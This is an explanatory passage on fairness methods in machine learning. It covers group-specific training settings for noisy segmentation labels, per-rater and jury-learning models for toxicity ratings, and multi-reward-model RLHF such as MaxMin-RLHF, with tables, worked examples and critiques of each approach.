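The network trains on both groups, each with its own settings. The finished model applies the settings of a chosen reference group to every image, so it doesn't need to know which group a new person belongs to. In the experiment with faces, where the researchers had shrunk only women's outlines, the model drew everyone's outlines in the style it had learned from men's.

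The table compares methods in two cases. In the first, half of the women's outlines were too small. In the second, which used photographs of skin lesions, the researchers had assigned loosely drawn outlines to half of the darker-skinned group. The gaps are in percentage points, measured with reference outlines.

| Training method | Gap, faces | Gap, skin lesions | Average score, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
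| Ordinary | 5.5 | 19.6 | 81.7 |
| Two fairness constraints together | 5.8 | 13.1 | 79.9 |
| Noise-robust loss | 6.6 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Group settings, reference chosen by hand | 0.5 | 6.7 | 85.8 |
| Group settings, reference chosen automatically | 4.2 | 6.2 | 87.4 |

A noise-robust loss gives less weight to labels that the model assigns low probability. When all of the women's outlines were too small, two methods for noisy labels left the gap at 21.1 and 21.3 points, compared with 21.0 for ordinary training. Group settings reduced it to 8.9. The fairness constraints failed on faces too, probably because they compared the model's output with the faulty outlines.

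The constraints narrowed the gap for skin lesions, but the average score fell, so the outlines for lighter skin must have become worse. Group settings narrowed the gap further and raised the average.

The main drawback is that the method depends on choosing the right reference group. The automatic version chooses the group whose labels the network fits best in the first five rounds of training. Parikh and colleagues report that it always picked the group with cleaner labels, yet it left a gap of 16.1 points when all of the women's outlines were wrong, possibly because the network spent a third of its training without the group settings. A network may also fit a group's labels best because that group's images are easier, so the researchers recommend an audit and an expert's judgment before choosing. If every group's outlines are wrong, the method will reproduce the reference group's errors.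 It could also erase a real difference if an object's edge looks different in the other group.

### Keeping each rater's answer

When groups disagree about what is offensive, there may be no single true label to recover, so developers can keep the individual ratings. In an early test on toxic comments, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models* (Balayn, 2018) found that models trained on individual ratings were fairer to minority opinions than models trained on majority votes. The models also needed information about each rater and a rebalanced data set.

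Fleisig and colleagues describe two later designs, both from 2022. For one of them, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and two co-authors built a model that predicts each rater's answer separately. The model can still report a majority verdict, but the spread of its predictions also shows how much people are likely to disagree. A platform could send the most disputed comments to human moderators.

Jury learning, a system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, lets the person using the model choose a "jury" with a particular mix of backgrounds. It predicts how each juror would rate a comment and reports those predictions and an overall verdict.

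Choosing the jury means deciding how much each group counts. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members would call a comment toxic, compared with 40 percent of other people. If the group has a share *w* of the seats, the expected share of "toxic" votes is

0.4 + 0.2*w*

This reaches one half only when the group has half the seats. If the group is a tenth of the population, a jury that mirrors the population will usually clear the comment. The developer can give the group more seats, but can't work out from the ratings how many it should have. Jury learning at least makes this choice visible, whereas a majority vote leaves it implicit in who the raters are.

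Fleisig and colleagues' model automates the choice. One part predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it. They trained the second part on Kumar's ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The table shows the average error with and without information about the raters.

| What the model predicts | Text only | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
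| One person's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average rating by members of the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| The same average, for comments that members found at least somewhat offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The errors remain largest for the comments that matter most. The part of the model that identifies the target is also unreliable, and when it names the wrong group, the predictions rely on the wrong people's judgments. That part named exactly the right groups for 58 of 100 comments and was at least partly right for 81.

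The improvement may come partly from recognising individuals. More than 91 percent of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to a single rater, so a full profile usually identifies one person. On the same data, jury learning's average error fell from 0.81 with demographics alone to 0.61 when it also had each rater's identification number. This fits the later finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographics add very little to predictions about people a model has never seen. The gains in the table may therefore be smaller for new raters.

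This also weakens the privacy benefit of leaving out identification numbers, since a detailed profile can reveal who someone is. Fleisig and colleagues found a less intrusive option. Race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem were together as good at predicting ratings as the full set of demographic answers, which included sexual orientation and religion.

### One reward model for each group

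A similar approach for chatbots is to replace the single reward model with several. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that training on one pooled score must fall short of what a distinct group could have had. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the raters shrinks. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developers expect to find.
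2. Estimate which reward model best explains each rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters it explains best, and repeat step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Train the language model to raise the *lowest* of the groups' average scores, with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The method sorts raters by their choices, so researchers don't have to ask about race or religion. But the data must show which choices came from the same person, and some preference datasets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, don't include this.

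Suppose the method perfectly separates the two groups from the earlier example, the 70 percent of raters who usually preferred answer a and the 30 percent who usually preferred answer b. The majority's reward model then scores answer a about 2.2 points higher than answer b, and the minority's does the reverse. The language model maximizes the lower of the two groups' average scores by giving each answer half the time. The table shows how often users would get the answer they would have chosen.

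| Training goal | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled score, with almost no drift penalty | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Highest score for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The minority gains 40 points and the majority loses 40. Because the rule ignores group size, the result would be the same if the minority were 1 percent of users. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first may accept this, but it would be hard to defend for everyday matters such as tone. The developers also decide how many groups to look for, and a group the method doesn't separate gets no protection.

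Developers also have to decide what counts as an equally good result for each group, which they can't learn from the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 2 points to every score in the majority's reward model wouldn't change any of its predictions. But the majority would then look better off, and the language model would give the minority's answer about 95 percent of the time.

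The rule works best when one answer can please everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues tested such a case on film reviews, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The majority wanted positive reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and neither group cared much about the other's preference. Training on one reward model produced very positive text but did not meet the minority's wish for short reviews. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, so the test gives little evidence about groups that want opposite things.

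Dividing the data by group makes the estimate of each group's preferences less certain. With 1,000 comparisons of the same two answers, the margin of error for the share who prefer one of them is about 3 percentage points. For a group that supplied 30 of those comparisons, it is about 18 points. Combining traits shrinks the groups further, since two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations.

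*MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. It proposes combining preferences in a separate step after the main training. *MiCRo* (2025) learns a mixture of reward models, then a "router" that sets how much each counts for a given request. The router needs only about 50 examples for each quality that users might care about. Because it relies on users stating what they want, it avoids guessing their wishes from their demographic group, but it can't help users who don't say. The benefit may also be modest for ordinary conversations, as it was in *PRISM-X*.

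### Repairing one reward model

Li and colleagues kept a single reward model and tried to make it treat groups more equally. They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would. They then trained the reward model to give these answers equal scores and penalized it for moving far from its original settings.

The team tested the method on two reward models. Averaged over nine traits, the difference in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. Scores on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 3 to 11 points. The team tried several penalty strengths on the test data and chose the best result, so the method might work less well on new data.

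The gap in agreement between groups can shrink without the model learning what the neglected groups want. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some poorly matched groups and fell slightly for some well-matched ones, so the correction seems to have done more than lower everyone's agreement. But training a model to be neutral between two groups' answers doesn't teach it which answer suits which person.

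### Simulated raters

Li and colleagues' correction uses GPT-4o to simulate raters from each group. Simulated raters are cheap and spare real people from reading abuse, but a demographic description contains too little information to reproduce a person's judgments. Hu and Collier's figures for Kumar's toxicity ratings suggest that even a simulator that made perfect use of the text and the rater's traits would leave about 65 percent of the variance unexplained.

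The simulated participants in *PRISM-X* predicted individual choices poorly and were much more alike than the real participants. This lack of variety is a particular problem for a correction that is supposed to preserve disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members find a comment toxic. If a simulator gives each member the group's most likely answer, all of them will call the comment toxic, and the other 40 percent's view will be lost, as it would be in a majority vote within the group. A developer could instead have the simulator answer "toxic" 60 percent of the time, but would first have to ask real members of the group to learn that figure.
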